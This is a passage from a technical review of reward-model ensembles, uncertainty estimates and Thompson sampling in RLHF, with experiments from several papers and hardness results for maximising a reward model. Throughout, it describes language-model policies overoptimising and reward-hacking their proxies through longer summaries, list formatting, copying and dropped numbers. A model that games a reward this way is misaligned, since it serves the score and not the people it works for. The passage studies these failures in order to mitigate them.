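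With 44M reward models and best-of-N up to N = 12,500, all three rules beat the average single reward model in final gold score, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives "up to 70%"). With noisy labels, optimising the mean eventually lowered the gold score, but neither cautious rule did so within this range. The experiment took roughly 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts.

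A percentage gain in reward depends on where the reward scale has its zero, so win rates are easier to interpret. With 44M reward models and noisy labels, the variance-penalised choice beat the single-model choice on 58.2% of prompts, and the plain mean's choice did so on 57.8%. With 1.3B reward models, the win rates were 73.8% and 72.3%. At these two sizes, nearly all of the benefit in best-of-N came from averaging. With 7M reward models, the penalty helped more, raising the win rate from 57.7% to 61.3%.

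Penalising variance mattered more under PPO. With 1.3B reward models, the variance-penalised policy beat the single-model policies 63.1% of the time, against 56.2% for the policy trained on the ensemble mean. With 7M models, the win rates were 59.0% and 50.8%, so using the mean gave almost no improvement. With 44M models, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold while PPO optimised the mean, so the policy was moving towards responses on which the members disagreed. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

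The cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation under PPO but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no visible loss of gold reward, and the result held when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which kept the gold score considerably lower. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three.

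These are good results, but the setting favours ensembles. Random label flips aren't biased towards any kind of response, whereas human raters may consistently prefer, say, longer ones. The gold model is itself a neural network trained on preferences, so any bias it shares with the proxies doesn't count as an error. Gao and colleagues listed the correlation between reward models among the reasons their synthetic results might not transfer to real raters.

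### Does disagreement predict error?

A year before Coste and colleagues' work, Gleave and Irving (2022) directly tested the assumption behind it in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained language model to judge summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. Each member started with its own random final layer and was trained on a random half of the comparisons, with each comparison counted twice.

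They needed to know the true probability that a rater would prefer each summary, so they trained one model on all the human comparisons, treated its predictions as the truth, and used it to relabel a subset of the data for the ensembles. For each pair of summaries, they compared the ensemble's error, measured by the KL divergence from the true probabilities, with the variance among its members. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, where disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. The different data subsets made no significant difference.

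The averaged predictions, however, were well calibrated. Summaries that the ensemble gave a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. An ensemble can therefore be well calibrated overall and still fail to separate model uncertainty from disagreement among raters.

Gleave and Irving also used the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label. At each step, the system selected one of 16 randomly drawn unlabelled comparisons. One version selected the comparison with the highest variance among the members' predictions. The other picked a member at random and selected the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward, a form of Thompson sampling. After 4,096 labels, neither was significantly more accurate than random choice. They suspected that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model were too similar, and suggested pretraining several models. They also extrapolated from their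 curve that thousands of members might be enough.

Cautious scoring may still work despite a correlation of 0.36. Gleave and Irving measured that correlation across ordinary summaries, but a cautious score needs to work on the unusual responses that optimisation finds. A weak overall correlation may be enough if disagreement is high for the worst of those responses. The growing variance that Coste and colleagues saw under PPO suggests that disagreement is sometimes high for them.

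### Different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues tried the remedy that Gleave and Irving had suggested. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch, differing only in their random seed, at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), producing helpful dialogue, and writing factually consistent news summaries. The reward models for the first two tasks were trained on human preferences, and those for the third on labels for whether one text supports another.

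The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often differed on which of 64 summaries scored highest. Two models with the same pretraining seed ranked the same summary first in 43% of cases, and two with different pretraining seeds in only 26%. Each model also tended to overestimate the summaries it ranked first. These scored 2.88 on average under the model that selected them, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 under models with different pretraining seeds. So the members of an ordinary ensemble, which are fine-tuned from one pretrained model, share part of each other's overestimates.

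The table compares single models with ensembles of five, using the mean score. A larger T5 model served as the judge.

| Reward model used | TL;DR win rate, best of 64, 3B | Dialogue win rate, best of 32, 3B | Dialogue reward after PPO, weakest KL penalty, 220M | Dialogue reward after PPO, best KL penalty, 220M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% | −0.35 | 1.43 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% | 0.04 | 1.50 |
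| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% | 1.22 | 1.75 |

Varying the pretraining seed helps most where optimisation is strongest. With the weakest penalty, PPO against a single small reward model pushed the judge's score below zero, while PPO against the ensemble with different pretraining seeds kept most of its gain. PPO against that ensemble still did better with a stronger penalty, so the policy was overoptimising at the weakest one.

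The T5 judge had learned from the same preference data as the reward models, which may have inflated all their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. PaLM 2's ratings also favoured ensembles but showed more overoptimisation under PPO than the T5 judge's had. In the *RewardUQ* experiments, a reward model's size and initialisation mattered most, which is consistent with the importance of pretraining.

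### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the optimised models wrote, and found five kinds of distortion that their best ensembles did not prevent:

- In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied more, and the longest passage taken from the post doubled in length.
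- News summaries trained for factual consistency became very short.
- News summaries also dropped numbers, since a summary with fewer specifics has fewer chances to be wrong.

Some of these can be traced to the data. Raters preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and optimisation turned a slight preference into an extreme one. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They think dropout and epistemic neural networks could have the same weakness.

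A little algebra shows why cautious scoring can't fix this. Write the score of member k for some response as

r_k = r_true + c + e_k

where c is the error that all members share and e_k is the member's own. The mean is r_true + c plus the average of the e_k, and the worst case is r_true + c plus the smallest e_k. The variance among members depends only on the e_k. However large c is, it passes through all three scores unchanged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of AI judges: disagreement carries information about errors specific to one judge and none about an error common to all.

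For the same reason, adding members helps only up to a point. If the errors of every pair of members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members leaves 60% of a single member's error variance, and averaging fifty leaves 51%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes a theoretical argument for averaging. It bounds the loss in true reward by the distance between the learned and true reward functions. Averaging reduces that distance only to the extent that the members' errors cancel.

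In practice, the members may all be biased in the same direction but by different amounts. Suppose five members overrate a list by 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 points. The mean overrates it by 2, the worst-case score by 1, and the variance-penalised score with λ = 0.5 by 1.6. Both conservative scores reduce the bias, but the worst-case score still includes the smallest overestimate. A large enough λ would remove all of the bias, but it would also subtract the same amount from the score of any good response on which the members disagreed as much.

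Eisenstein and colleagues' results mostly fit this analysis. In the PPO runs on dialogue with the smallest reward models and the weakest penalty, they also tried subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. This raised the judge's score from 0.04 to 0.24 for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, but lowered it from 1.22 to 0.64 for ensembles with different pretraining seeds. On Reddit summaries, both effects were in the same direction but smaller. Disagreement apparently could not identify the errors that remained in the more diverse ensembles.

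The evidence on lists is weaker than the rest. The five distortions come from runs that optimised the ensemble's mean score, and when each member was optimised alone, the share of lists reached about 50% for only three of the five. Optimising the worst-case score might therefore have limited the increase in lists. For the length of Reddit summaries and for the short, number-free news summaries, optimising any one member shifted the outputs in the same direction.

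Sample answers from Coste and colleagues also include an error that all the reward models in the ensemble seem to have missed. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with the variance penalty named the right airport but put it about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown. The five reward models have 44 million parameters each and probably never learned where the airport is, so combining their scores doesn't help.

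Later work has found more sources of shared error. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in reward models' values to their base models, Llama or Gemma. The differences persisted even when the source and amount of preference data were the same. T5 copies that differ only by seed would share any such bias, because they learn from samples of the same corpus. Mixing base models could turn some shared biases into visible disagreement, but probably not all. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve maths problems with the judgements of several evaluator models as its reward. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training it still kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

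*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested three reward-model designs meant to resist reward hacking, one of which averages the weights of several models. All three scored biased responses above unbiased ones, and the share of biased responses grew with N in almost the same way for each.

### Caution and curiosity

Gleave and Irving had named two uses for an ensemble, making optimisation more cautious and choosing which comparisons to label. The first use means avoiding responses on which the reward functions disagree, while the second means looking for them. In the four-function example, a cautious system shows the user A, on which all the functions agree, but a system choosing comparisons to label has a rater compare B with C, on which they disagree most.

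Errors in the uncertainty estimate also have different consequences in the two uses. If disagreement wrongly flags a comparison as informative, one label is wasted. If it fails to flag an overrated response, a strong optimiser may find that response and produce it repeatedly. A rough measure of uncertainty might therefore be good enough for choosing comparisons to label but too weak to guard against overoptimisation, although the experiments came out closer to the reverse. Coste and colleagues found clear gains, while Gleave and Irving found none in their labelling test. However, Gleave and Irving drew only on a fixed pool of existing summaries, and they note that newly written pairs might have been more informative.

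When all members of an ensemble share an error, the method of choosing queries affects whether a rater can correct it. Suppose all members overrate lists equally. Selecting responses with high variance gives no reason to show lists to a rater. Thompson sampling will probably show them, because the response that maximises any member's score will probably be a list, and a rater who rejects it supplies the missing correction to every member. A shared underestimate is harder to discover because no member selects the response and the members don't disagree about it, so a rater would see it only by chance.

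Such corrections have to continue for as long as the optimisation does. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an experiment in which a new reward model was trained on examples of a policy's exploits. Optimising against the new model again raised the score on a separate benchmark and then lowered it, and most of the exploits were new.

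## 2024 to 2026: cheaper ensembles and tests of their uncertainty

An ensemble of K reward models takes K times the memory of one, and Eisenstein and colleagues' best version also requires pretraining K language models. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get many reward functions from a single pretrained backbone. They have mostly judged these methods by the quality of a language model's responses after optimisation. That doesn't show whether disagreement between the reward functions measures ignorance, because averaging their scores improves responses even if it doesn't. Coste and colleagues' best-of-N experiments showed this benefit from averaging.

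### Heads and adapters on a shared backbone

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared three designs. Let M be the number of parameters in the backbone, L the number in a linear head and A the number in an adapter, which is a small trainable correction to the backbone.

| Design | Parameters | What differs between members |
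|---|---|---|
| Separate models | K(M + L) | The head and the whole fine-tuned backbone |
| Heads on a shared backbone | M + KL | The head |
| Adapters on a shared backbone | M + KL + KA | The head and a small change to the backbone |

The usual adapter, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds BA, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

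Heads on a shared backbone all receive the same features, so they can differ only in how much weight they give each one. If the backbone maps a response with the right date and one with a wrong date to nearly the same vector, every head will probably give the two nearly the same score, and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty about which is better will be low.

Adapters recover some of this uncertainty because each one changes the features. But they performed poorly on a backbone that had not been trained to predict rewards, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the whole backbone on one preference dataset, then trained the separate adapters and heads on another. All ensemble members therefore start with any errors the backbone learned in the first stage.

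Every three-member ensemble design that could be run on LLaMA 7B raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the responses over those of a fixed baseline. In best-of-N, with N between 50 and 200, adapters did as well as separate models. Under PPO, three separate models could not be loaded at once, and adapters did better than heads. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn questions, adapters scored 4.35 and heads 4.20, each with a margin of error of about 0.1, so the lead is suggestive at most. Subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation from the mean did about as well as using the mean alone, so the gains probably come from averaging, and the members' disagreement may have contributed nothing.

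Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary adapter ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the members were too alike. They added a term to the training objective that pushes the members apart. It stacks the members' A matrices on top of one another and favours a large value of

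(sum of the singular values) / √(sum of the squared singular values)

For two members with rank-1 adapters, the ratio is 1 if the two rows are identical and √2, about 1.41, if they are perpendicular and equal in length.

This makes the members different, but not necessarily by the right amount. The spread of their scores depends on the weight the developer chooses for the term as well as on the data. Two adapters can also respond to different directions of their input and still produce similar scores. The published loss is a more serious problem for Thompson sampling, which would follow one member at a time. It fits only the mean of the members' scores to the raters' choices, so no individual member has to fit those choices.

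### A Gaussian around one trained model

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on that model's weights, with a width that depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied it to the weights w of a LoRA adapter, in three steps:

1. Train the adapter as usual, which gives the most probable weights w*.
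2. Compute the curvature H of the negative log-likelihood at w*. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1/τ on each weight, the approximate posterior is N(w*, S), where S = (H + τI)⁻¹.
3. Replace the reward by its linear approximation around w*, which is r(x, y) + g(x, y) · (w − w*), where r is the trained model's score and g is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights.

A linear function of a Gaussian variable is Gaussian, so the reward of each response has the distribution

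N( r(x, y), g(x, y)ᵀ S g(x, y) )

In the earlier example, seven of ten raters preferred y, and the model's single weight is the reward difference. The best-fit weight is 0.85. Each comparison adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the curvature, so if τ is negligible the variance is 1/2.1 and the standard deviation is 0.69. For a new pair whose features differ three times as much in the same direction, the predicted difference is 2.54 and the standard deviation is 2.07. In a direction that no comparison covers, H is zero and the variance stays at its prior value. Uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the data by construction, at least when distance is measured in the model's own features.

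Each draw of w from N(w*, S) gives a complete reward function, so the number of functions is no longer limited to K. But the functions all lie close to one solution. Another training run might have found a solution that fits the comparisons equally well but ranks new responses differently, and the Gaussian leaves such solutions out. Yang and colleagues also tried placing a Gaussian around each member of an ordinary ensemble, which includes some of them.

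Yang and colleagues used the distribution only to penalize uncertain responses, subtracting a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from each response's score. They then ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The reward model had 70 million parameters and the gold model 7 billion. When they selected responses with the plain reward model, the gold score fell at large N. Both penalties gave better results, with little difference between them. Selecting by the mean score of an ordinary ensemble also did much better than using the single model.

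### Merging the members into one model

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned K reward models and then averaged their weights:

w_avg = (1/K) Σ_k w_k

The merged model takes no more memory or computation to run than a single reward model. Averaging the members' weights works because they all start from the same pretrained model and stay close enough together that the reward is nearly linear in the weights between them. The merged model's score is therefore close to the average of the members' scores, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a model that performs badly. Ramé and colleagues checked that the merged model was at least as accurate as its members were on average.

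The members must still differ for averaging to help. Ramé and colleagues varied the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and started members from different points along the supervised fine-tuning run. Eisenstein and colleagues found that different pretraining seeds were the most useful source of diversity in their experiments, but Ramé and colleagues could not have used them because weight averaging fails for networks trained from scratch.

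Ramé and colleagues also swapped 25% of the training labels and compared a merged pair of models with an ensemble that averaged the same two models' scores. The merged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels and was more accurate on summaries written by other language models. Their explanation uses a simplified two-layer network in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. With many members, the feature's weight is proportional to p in the ensemble's score but to p² in the merged model's, because both layers must contain it. A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore outweighs one that 10% learn by 9 to 1 in the ensemble and by 81 to 1 in the merged model. Merging thus reduces the influence of errors that only single runs memorise, but a bias that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight.

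In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, a policy trained with the merged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The judge was a large language model that followed the same procedure used to label the training data, so any bias in that procedure counts as correct. Merging ten models instead of six delayed the eventual collapse but didn't raise the peak. The merged model also beat score averaging, though for computational reasons that comparison used only two members.

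Merging produces a single reward function, which leaves nothing to sample from and no disagreement to measure. This function can therefore be used in a greedy system but not for Thompson sampling. A developer could keep the individual members for sampling, but would then have to store and run an ordinary ensemble.

### Calibrated probabilities

A faithful approximation of the posterior should give calibrated probabilities, meaning predicted win rates that match the actual ones. Its uncertainty should increase with distance from the training data. It should also correctly predict how the scores of several responses vary together.

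Calibration has had the most thorough testing. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, put four methods through the same procedure:

| Method | Source of the many reward functions |
|---|---|
| Small heads | 20 two-layer networks on a frozen backbone |
| Adapters | 8 LoRA adapters of rank 16, each with a linear head |
| Dropout | 20 random masks before the last layer of a language model trained directly on the comparisons |
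| Bayesian linear head | A Laplace approximation to one linear head on a frozen backbone |

The dropout method derives a response's reward from how much training raised the language model's probability of producing that response, and it uses no separate reward model.

The backbones were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained to predict rewards on about 26 million comparisons. The adapter and dropout experiments used backbones of at most 4 billion parameters because they needed more computation. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). The final test was RewardBench, a standard benchmark of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

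Each method gives a score and an uncertainty u for every response, from which *RewardUQ* builds an interval of a fixed multiple of u on either side of the score. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The ranking of methods combines accuracy with confidence:

score = C_right / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − C_wrong / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

where a is the accuracy, and C_right and C_wrong are the shares of all comparisons on which the model is confidently right and confidently wrong.

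The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that keep the backbone frozen improved a lot when they started from a Skywork reward model. On a generic Qwen3 model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the features. Larger backbones brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. It recommends starting from a backbone already trained to predict rewards, which most earlier work did not do.

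That is sound practical advice, but it mostly concerns feature quality. A head trained on 62,000 comparisons treats the features learned from 26 million others as known, so its uncertainty covers only the last and smallest stage of learning.

The ranking score can also be higher for a model that is confident about everything than for one whose uncertainty is informative. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident on 40 of those 80 and on 4 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its confident predictions are 91% accurate, compared with 80% overall, so its uncertainty is informative, and it scores 0.37. A model that gets the same 80 right but is confident about all 100 scores 0.40. *RewardUQ* limits this problem by first discarding settings with poor calibration on a validation set, and acknowledges that the score involves trade-offs.

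The winning method's uncertainty also differs somewhat from what the Laplace formula gives. In the exact formula, a comparison with a predicted win probability q has a weight of q(1 − q) in the curvature, which is never more than 1/4. Following earlier work, *RewardUQ* gives every comparison a weight of 1, so that adding new comparisons takes little computation. In directions with plenty of data, the standard deviation is then at most half of what the exact formula gives. The intervals extend only 0.5 of these standard deviations on either side, compared with 2 for the small heads and dropout. Narrow intervals produce more confident predictions, which may be part of why this method ranked so well.

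All four methods were similarly well calibrated. *RewardUQ* sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gap between the predicted and actual win rates. This average gap stayed below 0.1 in the paper's detailed comparison of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The smaller model's predictions clustered near 50%, and its more extreme predictions were slightly overconfident.

A second measure is how far the actual win rate falls outside the predicted bounds. This error was below 0.01 in the same comparison, but the test is easy to pass because bounds of 0% and 100% would give an error of zero. The first measure depends only on the central prediction, so a single ordinary reward model could do well on it. Neither measure establishes that the ensemble's members disagree by the right amount, and Gleave and Irving's ensemble had already shown that good calibration does not establish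 this.

Before measuring calibration error, Zhai and colleagues rescaled the reward differences so that the largest in the test set corresponded to 99% confidence. Their errors of 0.48 to 0.52 are therefore not comparable with the much lower ones above.

### Uncertainty away from the training data

To test the second property, Zhai and colleagues measured how the standard deviation among five members changed as reinforcement learning moved a summarisation model away from its starting point. With ordinary adapters, the disagreement rose steeply up to a KL divergence of about 50, but then did little to distinguish good summaries from the overoptimised ones that appeared between 50 and 100. With the diversity term, it rose more gradually over the whole range. Optimising the mean of the diverse ensemble still led to overoptimisation, but subtracting the standard deviation from the reward prevented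 it. The disagreement evidently helped identify where the reward was wrong, which Zhang and colleagues' experiments had not shown.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that part of the spread in ensemble members' scores may be meaningless, because each member's zero point is arbitrary. *RewardUQ* addresses this with the same penalty as Eisenstein and colleagues. Measuring the spread in the difference between two responses' scores, instead of the spread in each score, would also remove the problem.

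Xu and colleagues instead trained one model that reads both responses together and predicts the reward difference directly. Its last layer converts the pair's features into random features φ, and the uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀSφ)

where S is a Laplace covariance like the one above and λ is a scaling factor. The value is close to 1 for pairs similar to the training data and rises with distance from them. The model divides its predicted difference by u, which moves unfamiliar pairs towards a 50% prediction. A constraint on the backbone's weights helps to keep unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones in feature space.

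Xu and colleagues trained the model on 6,766 comparisons. Its average uncertainty was consistently higher on two outside benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, than on the training data or held-out comparisons from the same source. The model was also wrong more often on pairs with higher uncertainty. To test whether the uncertainty estimates were useful, the researchers sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before judging, and compared the result with sending the same number of random pairs.

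| Benchmark | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 gives 92.3% on RewardBench, so the uncertain 42.5% of pairs account for most of the possible gain. Choosing pairs by uncertainty helped less in reinforcement learning. With about 18% of pairs sent to the judge, the trained model won 29.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 28.5% when pairs were chosen at random and 28.1% when none were sent.

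This is better evidence than calibration alone, because the uncertainty had to identify particular errors. But the uncertainty may partly reflect how difficult the pairs are, and a pair can be difficult however many comparisons the training set contains. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs than on random ones, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the uncertain pairs were harder. They didn't compare their measure with an ensemble's disagreement.

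Predicting differences directly can leave Thompson sampling without an argmax, because the predictions need not be consistent with a single score per response. For example, the model may predict that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

### Several responses at once

The third property matters because Thompson sampling compares many responses under the same drawn reward function. Suppose response A has a known reward of 0, and ten other responses each have a Gaussian reward with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Thompson sampling chooses A only when none of the ten drawn rewards is above 0. That happens 18% of the time if the ten rewards are independent, but 84% of the time if they always rise and fall together. Each response's reward distribution is the same in both cases, and so is the predicted probability that it beats A, so testing one such comparison at a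 time can't distinguish the two cases.

Heads, adapters and the Laplace approximation all provide joint predictions, since each draw is a complete reward function. Under the Laplace approximation, for example, the covariance between the rewards of y and y′ is g(x, y)ᵀ S g(x, y′). But Yang and colleagues use only the variance of each response's reward. *RewardUQ* calculates the largest plausible difference between two responses by subtracting the bottom of one's interval from the top of the other's, which ignores any correlation between their scores. *RewardUQ* also scores one comparison at a time, as Xu and colleagues do.

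A direct test would score each method by the probability it gave to the whole set of choices the raters made. In the earlier example of two comparisons with even odds, if the first-listed response won both, the model that ignores the index z would have given that outcome a probability of 25%, and the model that uses z would have given it 41%.

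## Why the best response under a reward model cannot be computed

After drawing a reward function from the posterior, Thompson sampling must find the response that the function scores highest, and a better posterior doesn't make this search easier. The search was trivial in the bandit simulations because there were only about 100 actions. A language model's actions are all the texts it could write, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^500 sequences of exactly 100 tokens. Hwang and Oh's regret bound depends on the number of possible responses only through its logarithm, but a search that lists every response takes time proportional to the number itself.

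The best single-token response can be found by scoring every token. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, using ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored about 128,000 tokens for each model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each built on Gemma. They stopped at one token because the number of combinations grows so quickly with length. At an assumed speed of 10,000 scores per second, searching all responses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 10 seconds for one token, 12 days for two and about 3,200 years for three.

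### Why the usual shortcuts fail

A search can be easy even when the number of options is huge. A route planner finds the shortest route between two cities without listing them all. Suppose a response's score were a sum of terms, one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. A program could then work from left to right and, at each position, keep only the best-scoring text ending in each possible token. It could discard the rest because any continuation would add the same amount to the score of every text ending in the same token. This method, dynamic programming, would need about 10^10 comparisons per position, or 10^12 for 100 positions.

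A reward model's score doesn't split up in this way, because the head's input is a vector that the backbone computes from the whole response. For the earlier question about the South African president, suppose a reward model gives "Cyril Ramaphosa" a score of 2, "Jacob Zuma" 0.5, and the mixtures "Cyril Zuma" and "Jacob Ramaphosa" −1 each. These can't be sums of a score for the first name and a score for the surname, because the two real names would then have the same total as the two mixtures, and the totals are 2.5 and −2. Scoring neighbouring pairs of words would be enough for a two-word answer, but in a long response the last sentence may contradict the first. Dynamic programming would then have to keep nearly every beginning, which amounts to listing them all.

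A search that improves a response one word at a time also fails on this example. From "Jacob Zuma", changing either word alone lowers the score, so the search stops before reaching "Cyril Ramaphosa".

Gradient ascent, the standard way to maximise a neural network's output, can be applied to the vectors that represent a reward model's input tokens. But only 100,000 points in that vector space correspond to tokens, so the search generally ends between them, and replacing each vector with the nearest token can change the score a lot. Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, describe the same obstacle for protein design, where a sequence of 100 amino acids, each chosen from 20 kinds, has more possibilities than the observable universe has atoms. They write that without usable gradients or other structure, maximisation would require going through every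 point.

A compromise is to use gradients only to suggest promising token replacements, then score the resulting texts and keep the best one. Christian and colleagues used one such method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, for responses of several tokens. It can find high-scoring sequences, but it provides no way to determine whether a better one exists.

Beam search builds several responses in parallel, one token at a time, and keeps the most promising. This works well for finding a language model's most probable text, because a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities and can only fall as the text grows. Once the search has a finished text with a probability of 0.01, it can drop every unfinished text below 0.01. No such rule applies to a reward, which can rise or fall with each added token. The reward model was also trained on complete responses, so its score for a partial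 response may not indicate how good the finished one could be. To guide the search reliably, the score for a partial response would have to be the highest reward that any continuation can reach, and computing that is the same maximisation over the remaining positions.

### What the hardness proofs cover

The known shortcuts fail, but only a proof could show that no shortcut exists. The closest proofs are about somewhat different networks.

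*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studies small recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and predict the next token. It proves that when string length is unlimited, no algorithm can determine for every such network whether any string has a probability above a given threshold. The proof builds, for any computer program, a network that simulates it. If the program eventually halts, some string has a probability of at least 0.25, and if it runs forever, every string has a probability below 0.12. An algorithm that finds the most probable string would therefore also determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

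If the probabilities of all finite strings sum to one, a program can eventually find the most probable string by listing them. Once the listed strings account for more than 95% of the probability, no other string can have a probability above 5%, so the program can stop if it has already found one above 5%. However, Chen and colleagues prove that the most probable string can be longer than any computable bound based on the network's size. Rewards don't sum to a known total, so a program listing responses can't use this method to tell when to stop.

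With a reasonable limit on length, the problem for these networks becomes NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would also efficiently solve thousands of other problems, such as scheduling and route planning with many stops, for which nobody has found one. The proof encodes yes-or-no choices as a string, and the network gives the string a probability above the threshold only if the choices satisfy every constraint in a puzzle. Getting arbitrarily close to the highest probability is also infeasible in general, unless all NP-complete problems have efficient algorithms.

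Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study networks that are closer to reward models. These are transformers that turn the last token's final vector into a single number, as many reward models do. They ask whether any input makes that number equal 1, and note that their results also hold when the question is whether any input makes it reach a threshold c. Given the argmax, we could answer this second question by comparing the argmax's score with c, so computing the argmax is at least as hard as answering it.

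| Scoring function | Limit on length | Difficulty of finding a string above a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic finite-state automaton | None | Efficient, by a shortest-path algorithm |
| Recurrent language model | None | Impossible in general |
| Recurrent language model, probabilities sum to one | Polynomial in the network's size | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder | None | Impossible in general |
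| Transformer encoder | n tokens, with n counted as part of the problem's size | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder with fixed-width numbers | None | Possible, but exponential time in the worst case |

The last row describes values stored in a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware. The impossibility results matter less in practice, because deployed systems limit response length, which leaves only finitely many responses to check.

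All of these results concern the worst case. The networks in the proofs have weights chosen by hand to encode a puzzle, and the transformer proof assumes a simplified form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions. The results rule out an efficient method that works for every such network, although the NP-complete cases depend on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP. They don't show that the argmax of a particular trained reward model is hard to find, and training might produce networks whose structure makes the search easier. The claim that nobody can compute the argmax of a real reward model rests on the size of the response space and the lack of a working shortcut.

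It is also hard to verify that a proposed response is the argmax. One run of the reward model gives the response's score, but showing that nothing scores higher requires an argument about all the other responses. Experimenters therefore can't measure how far the best of 1,000 samples falls short of the argmax. They can only check whether the best of a larger sample, such as 10,000, scores higher.

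### K members, K searches

An ensemble requires a separate search for each member, because each has its own maximiser. Christian and colleagues found very different token rankings among their ten reward models, even among models from the same developer. Members of an ensemble are more alike than that, but Eisenstein and colleagues' models often disagreed even about which of 64 summaries was best. Two members would probably almost never share a maximiser over all possible texts.

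With an ensemble of K reward models, Thompson sampling needs only one search per response. Finding the best response under every member takes K searches, and the solution for one member is at best a starting point for the next. Maximising the ensemble's mean takes one search, but each evaluation requires running all K members.

For systems that learn from their users, Liu and colleagues choose both responses in a comparison by Thompson sampling. They redraw the reward function for the second response until its maximiser differs from the first response. This takes few draws when the ensemble members disagree about the best response. If 19 of 20 members share a maximiser and the first draw picks one of those 19, finding a different second response takes 20 draws on average, and if all 20 share it, the redrawing never ends.

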